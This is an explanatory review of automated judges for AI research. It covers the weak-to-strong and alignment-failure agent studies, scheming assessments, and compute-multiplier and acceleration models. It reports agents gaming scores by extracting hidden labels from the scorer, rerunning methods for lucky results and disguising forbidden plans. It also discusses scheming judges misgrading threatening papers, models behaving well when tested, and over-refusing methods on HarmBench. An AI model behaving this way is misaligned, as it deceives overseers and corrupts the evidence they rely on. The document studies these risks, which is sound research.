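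Earlier studies that Aouad and colleagues cite found that ensembles reduce over-optimisation without eliminating it. Newer evidence suggests that language models share many errors. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, the weaker judge made about seven times as many errors as the stronger one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. When Wong and colleagues trained a model against one monitor, that monitor's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three monitors not used in the training fell by 30% to 34%, so an ensemble of these monitors would also have lost much of its accuracy.

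Fresh ground truth addresses the cause more directly, because it provides new evidence about the work the model has learned to produce. It is also the remedy best supported by evidence from research itself. New experiments on top-rated proposals kept LM2LM's judge useful, while a judge with fixed records became worse than guessing. Collecting more data of the original kind would do much less. The formula from Aouad and colleagues implies that raising the number of labels from 300,000 to 3 million would increase the achievable gain by about 9%. Their theory assumes that the developer chooses the comparisons in advance, so it doesn't show how much targeted labels could add.

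Fresh labels can also go out of date. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on examples of cheating from three earlier programming runs, and the probe suppressed cheating in repeats of those runs and in seven new ones. But in the new runs, the model's internal activity still shifted in ways that lowered the probe's score, so the developer would probably need to keep collecting new examples.

If none of this works, a developer can stop training early. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap stopped shrinking within 100 updates of the point where the panel's scores peaked, while the training judge's scores kept rising. But they ran each setup only once. Wang and colleagues had an agent read the training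 logs, and the best version of the agent located the start of hacking to within 20 updates on average.

### What to report besides accuracy

The protocol in *Rubric Dropout* is a good starting point. Every 20 updates, the model is tested on tasks unlike those in training, and both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade its answers. The paper reports the stronger judge's score, the gap between the two scores, and the share of criteria that only the training judge counts as met. It also reports the reward on the training tasks, to check that a remedy isn't just slowing learning.

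Using a stronger language model to judge research isn't enough, because the models in the study by Liu and colleagues learned to fool one. Developers should check at least some of the judge's scores against experiments or expert opinion, including scores for the work it rates highest. They should also report how many updates the test lasted and when true quality peaked, since some models took hundreds of updates to find a flaw in the judge.

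An overall error rate also doesn't show which of the judge's errors a model is likely to exploit. A more useful report would list how often the judge passes each known kind of bad work and how often the model produces it. The second figure has to be measured again for every new model. In the runs by Lyu and colleagues, one judge held up in two training runs on hard problems but failed in a third, in which the model started with different habits.

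## Which alignment research an automated judge can grade

For some alignment research, developers have no better evidence to check a judge against, because the result that matters is the behaviour of an AI system that nobody has built yet. Other alignment research comes with a score almost as clear as the result of a programming test. The tasks fall into three groups, depending on what could grade them.

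| Kind of task | Example | What could grade it |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a numerical target | Train a strong model well using only a weaker model's labels | A program that compares predictions with hidden answers |
| Testing an empirical claim | "A fix tuned on one safety benchmark won't work on others" | New experiments, and judgement about what they mean |
| Arguing about future systems | "The next model isn't secretly pursuing aims of its own" | Judgement of the argument |

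In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides research in much the same way, into "number go up" work, normal science and conceptual research. A single project can include more than one kind. For example, a project might show that a method scores well on a measurable task, but rely on argument to support the claim that the task resembles supervising future AI systems.

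### Training a strong model from weak labels

People may eventually have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers study a small version of this problem called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels, including the wrong ones. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents work on it. Language models already help to build their successors, and Anthropic wanted to know whether these models could also speed up alignment research (*Automated Alignment Researchers*, 2026).

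The metric is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{a - a_{\text{weak}}}{a_{\text{true}} - a_{\text{weak}}}$$

Here $a$ is the strong model's accuracy after training with the weak labels, $a_{\text{weak}}$ is the weak teacher's accuracy, and $a_{\text{true}}$ is the strong model's accuracy after training with correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and correct labels would bring the strong model to 80%, a method that brings it to 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

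The main task was to predict which of two chat responses is better. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days. Their combined work took 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

The comparison favored the agents. The researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and submit as many solutions as they liked to the program that calculated PGR. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the unlimited submissions effectively turned their test set into a validation set, so some of the 0.97 probably comes from picking lucky results.

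The best method also worked on two new tasks, checking mathematical answers and checking code, so luck doesn't explain all of its success. Another of the agents' methods worked on mathematics but failed on code. It relied on the strong model's untrained predictions, which were much weaker on code. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They suspect that they didn't get a good enough signal from the model, but they haven't tried the alternatives.

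The agents did better when each started from a different broad research direction. Without these directions, they soon concentrated on a few ideas, such as training a model on its own predictions.

They also gamed the score in ways that none of the researchers had predicted:

- On mathematics, they found that the most frequent answer to a problem was often correct.
- On code, they worked out which solutions came from the same model and which of these groups tended to be right. They also wrote and ran unit tests.
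- They trained models with many random seeds, kept the luckiest one and used it to train the next generation.
- They extracted hidden labels from the scoring program by changing one answer in a submission and leaving the rest alone. If the PGR rose, the new answer was right. They did this for the five examples they were least sure about.

The shortcuts on mathematics and code used neither the weak teacher's labels nor the strong model's knowledge, so a method could achieve a high PGR on those tasks without any weak-to-strong supervision. Some shortcuts also worked on test data chosen to differ from the training data, which is the usual way to catch overfitting. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extreme, such as ten across hundreds of hours of work. Wen and colleagues used the chat task for the main experiment because it was harder to game, and they recommend testing every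 method on entirely new datasets.

PGR is about as good a score as alignment research offers, because it is objective and each training run took less than two hours. Even so, people had to read what the agents were doing to find out which scores were meaningful.

### Reducing ten known failures

Other projects have given agents the goal of making a model misbehave less. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduces failures such as sycophancy and political bias. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports a larger study covering ten failures: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

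For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours on a small open model. They read the literature, proposed training methods and shared their results. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one processor. A separate program then tested the trained model on three to five safety benchmarks and calculated, for each benchmark $b$, the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

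$$c_b = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

The agents' target was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would have an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%, and a method that made no progress on one benchmark would score zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's performance on general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

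According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced nearly all the failures in tests with Petri, an auditing tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

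For a human baseline, Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. The researchers had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea and submitted 30 ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of work.

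Chen and colleagues say this isn't a direct comparison, mainly because the researchers couldn't test their ideas and improve them. This is a serious handicap because a method scores zero if it fails to improve even one benchmark, and someone who never sees a result can't fix that. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy scores, which biases it upwards. Chen and colleagues add that researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and resources, might have had stronger ideas.

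In the deception results, the agents' advantage depends heavily on which methods are compared. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the human researchers, but the 85% is an average over the best methods from several runs, while the 20% is an average over all the human ideas. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one. Both methods trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as without it. Much of the agents' advantage may therefore have come from repeated testing. Consistent with this, 30 runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

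The agents cheated less visibly than in the weak-to-strong experiment. They never saw the test examples, and a monitor checked their code before each training run. A later check found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent reran an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, it imitated a benchmark's format in its training data or disguised a forbidden plan. One lucky rerun ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted, but none of the cheating attempts are among the methods the study reports.

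The blog version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, says that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The paper drops "reliably" from the title and refers instead to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations". This phrase is more accurate, because language models grade the answers on some of the benchmarks, and people chose what every benchmark measures.

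In a further trial, an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours, its best data had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples. But the agent was trying to improve the Petri score itself, so Petri was not an independent test in this trial.

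### Claims that an experiment can check

Chen and colleagues also tested their assumption that agents need several benchmarks to find a fix that works generally. One team of agents worked only on the Open Prompt Injection benchmark. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap there, but 2.0% and -11.9% on two other prompt-injection benchmarks. The researchers then gave three teams of eight agents one jailbreak benchmark per team. All three teams improved on their own benchmark, but the average change on benchmarks they hadn't seen was within 0.03 of zero.

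The experiment also shows that a single benchmark can score flawed methods above acceptable ones. On HarmBench, which measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap, while acceptable methods closed 28.6%. In the most extreme case, the model complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

An automated judge could grade a claim like this by rerunning the experiment or predicting its result. It would also have to decide how far the finding extends, since a result from two failures on small models may not hold for other failures or for large models.

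Clear measurements can still be hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues used Petri to audit methods from four levels of the leaderboard, from the worst to the best. On deception, where a lower audit score is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the bottom of the leaderboard scored 8.1, one near the middle scored 5.4, and the winner scored 5.7. Moving from the middle of the leaderboard to the top therefore brought no measurable gain in the audit.

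This could be over-optimisation. Such small models may also have already been about as safe as half an hour of training could make them, or safety may have kept improving too slowly to be visible across four methods. Chen and colleagues leave the question open, but more experiments could distinguish these explanations.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about evaluating work of this kind. He thinks people have a good record of evaluating normal science, because they can check interpretations against new experiments or with formal methods such as mathematical proof. He expects much of alignment research to be about as hard to evaluate as physics or biology. But he notes that if ordinary pretraining turned out to produce models with hidden aims, researchers would have to experiment with pretraining itself, and the compute required could grow very quickly.

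### Arguments about systems that nobody has built

Before releasing a new model, a developer needs to know how likely the model is to be scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute call such an estimate an overall safety assessment. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, they argue that automated research could produce assessments that are convincing but badly wrong, even if none of the AI agents is trying to deceive anyone.

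A developer can't safely test whether a powerful model would cause serious harm by giving it the chance to do so. Researchers instead use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, small models trained to misbehave, and probes of a model's internal activity. Someone then has to judge how much the results reveal about the real system.

Another reason is that the pieces of evidence depend on one another. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a model isn't scheming but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of scheming is 50% before anyone reads the papers, and that each paper's test always gives a reassuring result if the model isn't scheming and does so half the time if it is. If the tests are independent, a scheming model has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten, so ten reassuring results lower the chance of scheming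 to about 0.1%. If the tests always agree with one another, the same ten results lower it only to about 33%.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case all ten tests would be reassuring whatever the model's aims. The probability of ten reassuring results from a scheming model becomes

$$0.9 \times \frac{1}{1024} + 0.1 \approx 0.101$$

and the chance that the model is scheming is

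$$\frac{0.101}{0.101 + 1} \approx 9\%$$

That is more than 90 times the first estimate, although every paper reported its results correctly. Another thousand papers based on the same theory would leave the chance at about 9%. A judge that graded the papers one at a time could give each full marks and miss the problem.

Bowkis and colleagues call tasks like this hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria for success, but it can still be easy to judge, as when people decide whether a photograph contains a bus. Fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise when human judgement is also systematically wrong. Training a model on human approval of such work would teach it to make the mistakes that people overlook.

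### Evaluating the output or the process

The judges described so far mostly grade an output, such as a plan, a paper or a trained model. Carlsmith calls this output-focused evaluation and contrasts it with process-focused evaluation, which considers how the output was produced. In his example, a physicist can check the equations in a string theory textbook, but a reader who can't do that can still ask who wrote the book and whether they know the subject. For AI research, process evidence includes how a developer trained the model that produced the research, how that model behaves on tasks people can check, and what its internal activity shows.

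Most real evaluations combine the two. A researcher who reads a colleague's paper usually has good reason to think the colleague was trying to get the right answer. The researcher has less reason to assume this about a model, which may have learned to please its reader, so the model's output needs closer checking.

Carlsmith thinks conceptual alignment research is the hardest kind to check. It includes work on what could go wrong with future systems, overall strategies, and safety arguments that no experiment can yet test. People can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing, and he thinks they have a weak record at this, since disagreements in philosophy and futurism can persist indefinitely. Alignment researchers also disagree about which existing work is good, and the researchers who scored proposals for TASTE disagreed too. The field is young, so there are few examples and few experts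 to learn from.

Carlsmith sees several ways around the difficulty. In scalable oversight, AI systems help people evaluate outputs, for example by breaking a question into smaller ones or debating both sides of it. These techniques don't have to work on superhuman research at first, because AI researchers as good as the best human experts would be a great help. He doubts that the techniques can make up for every gap in expertise. For example, he doesn't expect a large team of untrained workers to evaluate new string theory well, even with AI systems debating it for them.

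Where judging a model's outputs works poorly, developers could rely more on evidence about how the model produces them. They could study how models behave when they move from tasks people can check to tasks people can't, and use interpretability to examine the models' internal workings. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three benchmarks that measure reasoning on questions without practical empirical tests. Such benchmarks could help developers choose a model, but developers would still have to assume that its skill extends to questions nobody can grade.

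Carlsmith mainly proposes that developers automate empirical alignment research first, since they can evaluate it best, and then use large amounts of it to test and improve the methods for evaluating everything else. For instance, agents could run thousands of experiments on debate, using questions whose answers the experimenters know. He is cautiously optimistic that reaching this stage won't require major conceptual advances that can't be tested. The weak-to-strong experiment is an early example of the approach, because a general solution would help people train models on tasks they can't grade well.

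Bowkis and colleagues are more doubtful. Suppose a developer trains a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it will learn to design a test that really reveals dishonesty. If the existing tests measure honesty badly, the model may learn only to predict their results, and the developer has no independent way to find out. They also argue that breaking a safety assessment into smaller parts leaves some that still require difficult judgement, and that current methods can't properly recombine answers whose errors are correlated.

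One proposal is to study these problems in cases where the correct answer is known. Non-experts could use an oversight method on questions that experts can answer, or agents could work on finished research projects that are too recent to be in their training data. Success in these cases would be good evidence for a method, but questions about much more capable systems might still be different in kind.

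### Whether alignment is a special case

The opposing view is that research is hard to evaluate in every field. A medical researcher can't wait to learn whether a drug cures Alzheimer's disease before deciding which experiment to run next. Physicists can spend years on a theory that leads nowhere, and neuroscientists complain of having too much data and too little theory. In capability research, a benchmark score may rise because a method exploits the benchmark. Researchers in all these fields rely on expert judgement and short-term substitutes for the results they care about.

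On this view, alignment research is unusual only in its last step, judging whether the work will make a very advanced system safe. As in other fields, reviewers can check whether an alignment paper is technically correct, whether other researchers can build on it, and whether a tool works under its stated assumptions. A reward for training an AI researcher would have to rely on these shorter-term signs in any field. Carlsmith accepts part of this argument. He expects companies to work hard on evaluating research because so many valuable tasks depend on it, and some of their solutions should carry over to alignment.

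Bowkis and colleagues reply that other fields can usually recover from their mistakes. For example, most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an ether. Experiments and a better theory eventually corrected them, and the delay did no great harm. But if a developer wrongly concludes that a powerful model is safe, the correction may come only after the model has caused a catastrophe. Carlsmith also worries that solutions from other sciences could arrive too late if AI capabilities are improving quickly.

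An automated judge could probably grade most individual alignment papers about as well as other machine learning papers. The case for automated grading is much weaker for overall safety assessments, where one error can matter more than thousands of correct judgements. Human researchers would face the same difficulty, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written work to make it worse. Agents can produce more research than people can read carefully, and they make mistakes that human reviewers aren't used to looking for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

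### When the judge's own aims are in question

If the judge is a language model, it may have the same problem that the research is meant to detect. A scheming judge could approve flawed safety tests or give low marks to work that would expose it. If it graded 99% of papers honestly and misgraded only the few that threatened its aims, it would still score very well on a test of accuracy.

The August study already used closely related models as researchers and judges. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, approved the code and looked for cheating afterwards. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because such attempts still tend to show up in Opus 4.8's written reasoning. It warns that this may not be true of future models.

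Even a judge with no hidden aims can share the researcher's blind spots. Bowkis and colleagues point out that copies of one model have the same weights and training, so they are likely to make correlated errors.

Auditing the judge doesn't fully solve the problem, because audits can miss serious faults. After cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits hadn't revealed misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for that behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. These should help with similar failures, but the company could write them only after it knew what to look for.

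Scheming would also undermine process-focused evaluation. A scheming model could behave well whenever it suspected a test, and a sufficiently capable one might disguise its internal activity. Carlsmith concludes that developers would then have to rely almost entirely on checking outputs, and that this would be safer for experiments and proofs than for conceptual arguments. A person or a trusted program can rerun an experiment without trusting the model that proposed it.

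He would prefer to avoid the situation, either by using AI systems that don't plan toward long-term goals of their own or by detecting and removing scheming first. If neither worked, he would consider slowing AI development before using models that might be scheming. He thinks getting alignment research from such models is very dangerous and should be at most a temporary measure, for work that people can check thoroughly.

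## Whether better judges speed capability research more than alignment research

A judge used to train models to do better research would help both capability and alignment researchers, but perhaps not equally. If it speeds up capability research much more, developers may be able to build a dangerous system before anyone knows how to make it safe. How serious this would be depends partly on how much AI development would speed up with better judgement.

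### How much compute good judgement saves

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures research taste by how much compute it saves. If an expert's experiments need 40 processor-hours to reach a certain score and a model's need 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. On this definition, doubling its researchers' taste would help a lab as much as doubling the speed of its processors.

The test has eight tasks from AI development, such as selecting pretraining data and training language models. To separate judgement from programming skill, the model under test only describes experiments and interprets their results, while the same agent, Claude Opus 4.8, always writes and runs the code. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on one H100 processor or 120 hours overall. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, who worked under the same limits and without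 AI help in designing experiments. The best expert attempt at each task became the baseline.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost $282 on average, while the experts' cost $9,123, including their pay. The interval is wide because there are only eight tasks and multipliers often differ between them by orders of magnitude. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before.

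The models' final scores have improved much more slowly than their speed at reaching good results. Relative to the experts' scores, they have doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no sign of acceleration. A language model classified 540 of the models' submissions by novelty and found none with a component new to the literature. The experts' submissions had none either, so the lack of novelty may be due as much to the tasks as to the models.

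The tasks are easier to judge than most research. Scoring usually takes under ten minutes and has little noise, and somebody else has already chosen the problem. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Neither drop is statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts in the baseline had seen the scoring method. But one would expect the multipliers to fall if much of the models' taste depends on having a clear score.

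TasteVal also measures the taste of existing models, so it can't show how much training against a judge would improve it. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that taste may have improved so far as a by-product of general progress, because developers may not yet train for it directly. If so, training against a good judge could make it improve faster.

### The parts of research that stay slow

Faster experiments speed up a project only to the extent that experiments were holding it up. Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering, describes this limit. If a share $p$ of the work becomes $s$ times faster and the rest stays the same, the speed-up of the whole is

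$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

For example, if experiments take up half of a project's time and better choices make that half 2.3 times faster, the project finishes 1.4 times faster. Even if experiments took no time, it would finish only twice as fast. AI as Normal Technology argues that if many bottlenecks remain, speeding up the parts that suit AI a hundredfold would speed up the whole only slightly. It predicts quick progress on problems with a clear score, such as making existing systems more efficient, but argues that this probably won't lead to explosive progress.

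A judge could speed up more of the work in some projects than in others. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, 82 improvements have made training 33 times faster. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates that each 1% of speed-up took about 16 hours of human work, according to The Decoder. Contributors spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work, so a judge that rejected bad ideas early could have saved much of that time. But when six AI models started from an already highly optimised version, they achieved little further speed-up. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples, because many researchers say agents have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit.

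Better AI systems could also help to build still better ones, so a modest speed-up might grow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out when this process would sustain itself, meaning that AI capabilities would keep accelerating without any growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. In their simplest calibration, the condition is

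$$r \times e \times c > 1$$

Here $r$ is the return to research, or how fast algorithms improve relative to growth in research effort. The second term, $e$, is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point of AI capability, and $c$ is how many points developers gain from a given proportional improvement in algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

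They set $r$ at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, and $c$ at about 6.5. The process therefore sustains itself if $e$ is above $1/6.5$, or about 15% more research effort per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so replacing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 would have to raise research productivity by about 15% to meet this condition.

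Cunningham and colleagues estimated the current value from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. The index had risen by 16 points since early 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still unclear, which implies a productivity gain of about 9% per point ($4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$). They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true value is probably lower, though it also seems to be rising. The calculation is very rough because there is almost no direct evidence on how research effort responds to capability.

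Cunningham and colleagues left research taste to future work, so Jaffe and Sherburn added it. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier has doubled every 4.6 index points, which is a growth of $\ln 2/4.6 \approx 0.151$ per point. If a share $a$ of research spending goes to experiments that AI directs, and a share $k$ goes to running the AI researchers themselves, then

$$e = 0.151a + \gamma k$$

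where $\gamma$ is how strongly the work of AI researchers improves with each point, which Cunningham and colleagues put between 0.15 and 0.3. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.25. A fully automated lab that split its spending equally between experiments and AI researchers would have $e = 0.20$, above the threshold of 0.154. But if human researchers received a third of the spending and the other two received a third each, $e$ would be 0.13, below the threshold. Whether taste tips the balance therefore depends heavily on how far developers have automated the rest of the lab.

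Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI progress. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They describe both calculations as naive extrapolations, not forecasts. For this one they had to assume that models are improving as quickly at choosing problems as at designing experiments, and TasteVal doesn't measure how well models choose problems.

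Even a self-sustaining acceleration could be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system whose overall efficiency $A$ depends on two algorithms, with $1/A = 1/A_1 + 1/A_2$. If both start at 1 and AI improves only the second, efficiency can at most double. They expect larger gains in work whose results are easy to verify, such as making finished models run faster, than in designing new architectures. A judge that could reliably score architectures before anyone trained them at full size would remove one of these limits, so it could matter more to AI development than another judge of easily measured work.

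### When a judge helps one field more

The same arithmetic shows how a judge could change the balance between the two fields. In this invented example, it makes 60% of capability work ten times faster but only 30% of alignment work, because less of alignment work has a usable score. The speed-ups are

$$\frac{1}{0.4 + 0.6/10} \approx 2.2 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1}{0.7 + 0.3/10} \approx 1.4$$

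The table shows what happens when the assumptions change.

| Share of capability work | Share of alignment work | Those shares become | Capability speed-up | Alignment speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 10 times faster | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 30% | 100 times faster | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 70% | 40% | 10 times faster | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 60% | 60% | 10 times faster | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Making the judged work 100 times faster instead of 10 times hardly helps alignment research, because the other 70% of alignment work takes as long as before. Extending the judge to another 10% of the work in each field helps capability research more, because less of its work remains slow. The gap closes only if the share of work the judge covers grows more in alignment than in capability.

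Suppose that at today's speed developers are four years of work away from a dangerous system, and that making it safe requires three years of alignment work. Without the judge, the alignment work finishes a year early. With the judge in the first row, capability work takes 22 months and alignment work takes 26, so the safety methods are four months late. If the judge sped up both fields equally, as in the last row, the alignment work would finish between five and six months early, but governments and safety teams may need the full year. Cunningham and colleagues note that sudden jumps in capability would leave less time to put safeguards in place.

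The example oversimplifies by treating each field as a fixed list of tasks. Some alignment experiments need a more capable model than anyone has yet, so they can't start until capability research produces one. Researchers may also respond to a judge by doing more of the work it can score. Alignment researchers could then publish many more papers without getting much closer to a safe system, because the slow 70% would still be unfinished.

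### Why capability research may gain more

Better judges may speed capability research more than alignment research, mainly because capability researchers can often check a judge against an easy and fairly reliable measurement, such as a model's error on new text. A developer can find out within hours whether a judge was right about a small training run, then correct the judge. Alignment researchers can do the same for some problems, such as weak-to-strong supervision, but not for predicting whether a future system will behave safely.

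This difference is real but easy to exaggerate. Carlsmith points out that capability research, like other empirical science, also involves creativity, interpreting data and choosing between experiments. Models that learn to flatter their users or cheat on coding tests slow capability research too. In his example, a developer asks a model for an overall plan for building very advanced AI and gets one that fails because it repeats the developer's own misconceptions. Checking a judge of the largest training runs is also expensive, because it requires measurements at that scale.

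Capability judges also have more records to learn from. Research world models became much more accurate when they could see past results. *TasteVal* suggests that models' ability to predict results is improving steadily but not very fast. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models have closed about half of the gap between the accuracy of repeating the previous score and the best accuracy that random variation allows. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap by October 2030. This progress is far slower than the three-month doubling of the compute multiplier, so better predictions alone probably don't explain the models' improving taste.

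The difference is partly due to alignment being a younger field and partly due to what researchers have chosen to collect. Anthropic's study of ten alignment failures produced 1,601 attempts, most of them scored. A judge could learn from records like these just as it can from pretraining experiments.

A third argument is that better judges would improve reinforcement learning in general. A developer who learns to stop a model from exploiting a judge of safety proposals could use the same method to train a coding assistant or a business adviser. Carlsmith makes this argument about scalable oversight, which he considers central to capability research too, and he accepts that the overlap may worry alignment researchers.

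This argument is convincing for general methods but weaker for a judge that depends on specialised evidence, such as examples of models that hide their aims. Such a judge might still make commercial products more trustworthy, but it is unlikely to help anyone find a better optimizer.

### How far the results from the two fields can be compared

Recent results seem to support the view that capability research is easier to judge than alignment research. Claude Opus 5 predicted the results of training experiments well in the study by Wang and colleagues, but performed close to chance on the safety proposals in TASTE, the test by Baig and colleagues.

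The first study reports correlations and the second reports accuracy on pairs, but correlations can be roughly converted to pairwise accuracy. If predicted and measured gains follow a joint normal distribution, a Spearman correlation of 0.774 means about 79% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.506 means about 68%.

| | Training and inference experiments | Safety proposals |
|---|---|---|
| What the judge compares | Specific changes to code or settings | Whole research proposals |
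| Source of the correct answer | A measured result | One researcher's scores |
| What else the judge sees | 34 to 536 past results | The researchers' scoring guide |
| Claude Opus 5's accuracy on pairs | About 79% | 51% |
| The same without past results | About 68% | Not applicable |

A difference of 28 points is large, but perhaps only part of it comes from the subject. The past results account for about 11 points. A repeated experiment also usually gives a similar result, while other researchers agreed with the answers in TASTE only 77% of the time, so even an excellent judge of research might score well below 100%. A change to one line of code is also much easier to assess than a four-month project. However, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs where a researcher saw a clear difference in quality, which should have made their test easier.

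Models can also struggle to predict how people react to research outside safety. *TastyBench*, an early study of research taste, found that leading models were poor at predicting how quickly papers gain citations, though the paper says citations are probably a flawed measure. When the correct answer is a measured result, models do better than chance in other sciences too. In *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), each model's top-ranked experiment was the best in its group 25% to 45% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 16% for a random choice. Models' accuracy may therefore depend more on whether they are predicting people's reactions or measured results than on the field.

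A fairer test would hold one of these factors fixed. Researchers could ask models to predict the results of alignment experiments, or to predict expert preferences between capability proposals. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) describes a method that would suit the first test. It takes a point where a project could go in two directions, runs both to completion, and counts a model's choice as right if that direction turned out better. Researchers could use this on any alignment project with a numerical score. If models did well, judges could speed up a larger share of alignment work than the TASTE results suggest. But the test couldn't cover arguments about future systems, because no results exist for them yet.

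### Why alignment research may gain more

A judge can catch mistakes as well as speed up research, and catching them may matter more in alignment research because other checks are weaker. When a capability researcher wrongly claims that a method lowers a model's error, the next large training run will probably reveal the mistake. A wrong claim that a method makes models honest could go unnoticed through many experiments, because a model may behave honestly in every test that researchers know how to run. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* warns that if AI systems behave badly while doing safety research, later models could be less safe in ways that are hard to detect.

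Another invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose each field publishes 100 findings, 10 of them wrong, and later experiments expose nine of the wrong capability findings but only three of the wrong alignment findings. A judge that catches 80% of the errors in each field would remove an average of 0.8 remaining errors from capability research and 5.6 from alignment research. Alignment research would benefit seven times as much, even though the judge is equally accurate in both fields.

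The argument's weak point is its assumption of equal accuracy. Errors that no experiment exposes are probably also the hardest for a judge to recognise, especially if it learned from experiments. If the judge caught only 10% of them, it would remove 0.7 of the seven wrong alignment findings and leave 6.3. Alignment researchers might even be worse off if they trusted the judge and did fewer checks of their own. The argument therefore supports building a trustworthy judge, but gives little evidence about whether anyone can build one.

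Capability errors aren't always easy to see, either. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the best experts first measured how much results varied by chance between runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance. An agent like this could build on lucky results for some time, and a judge that caught them would save compute. The delay usually does limited harm, though, because a method that doesn't work will eventually fail to improve a larger model.

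Judges can already catch some false safety claims. In the weak-to-strong experiment, people had to find the agents' shortcuts, but an automated judge with access to the code and logs could check far more of the agents' work than people can. The same judge would catch an agent that reran a capability experiment until it got a good result by chance, so capability and alignment research would both benefit. The benefit is probably larger for safety claims, because customers can test a model's capabilities themselves but often have to rely on the developer's evidence that it is safe.

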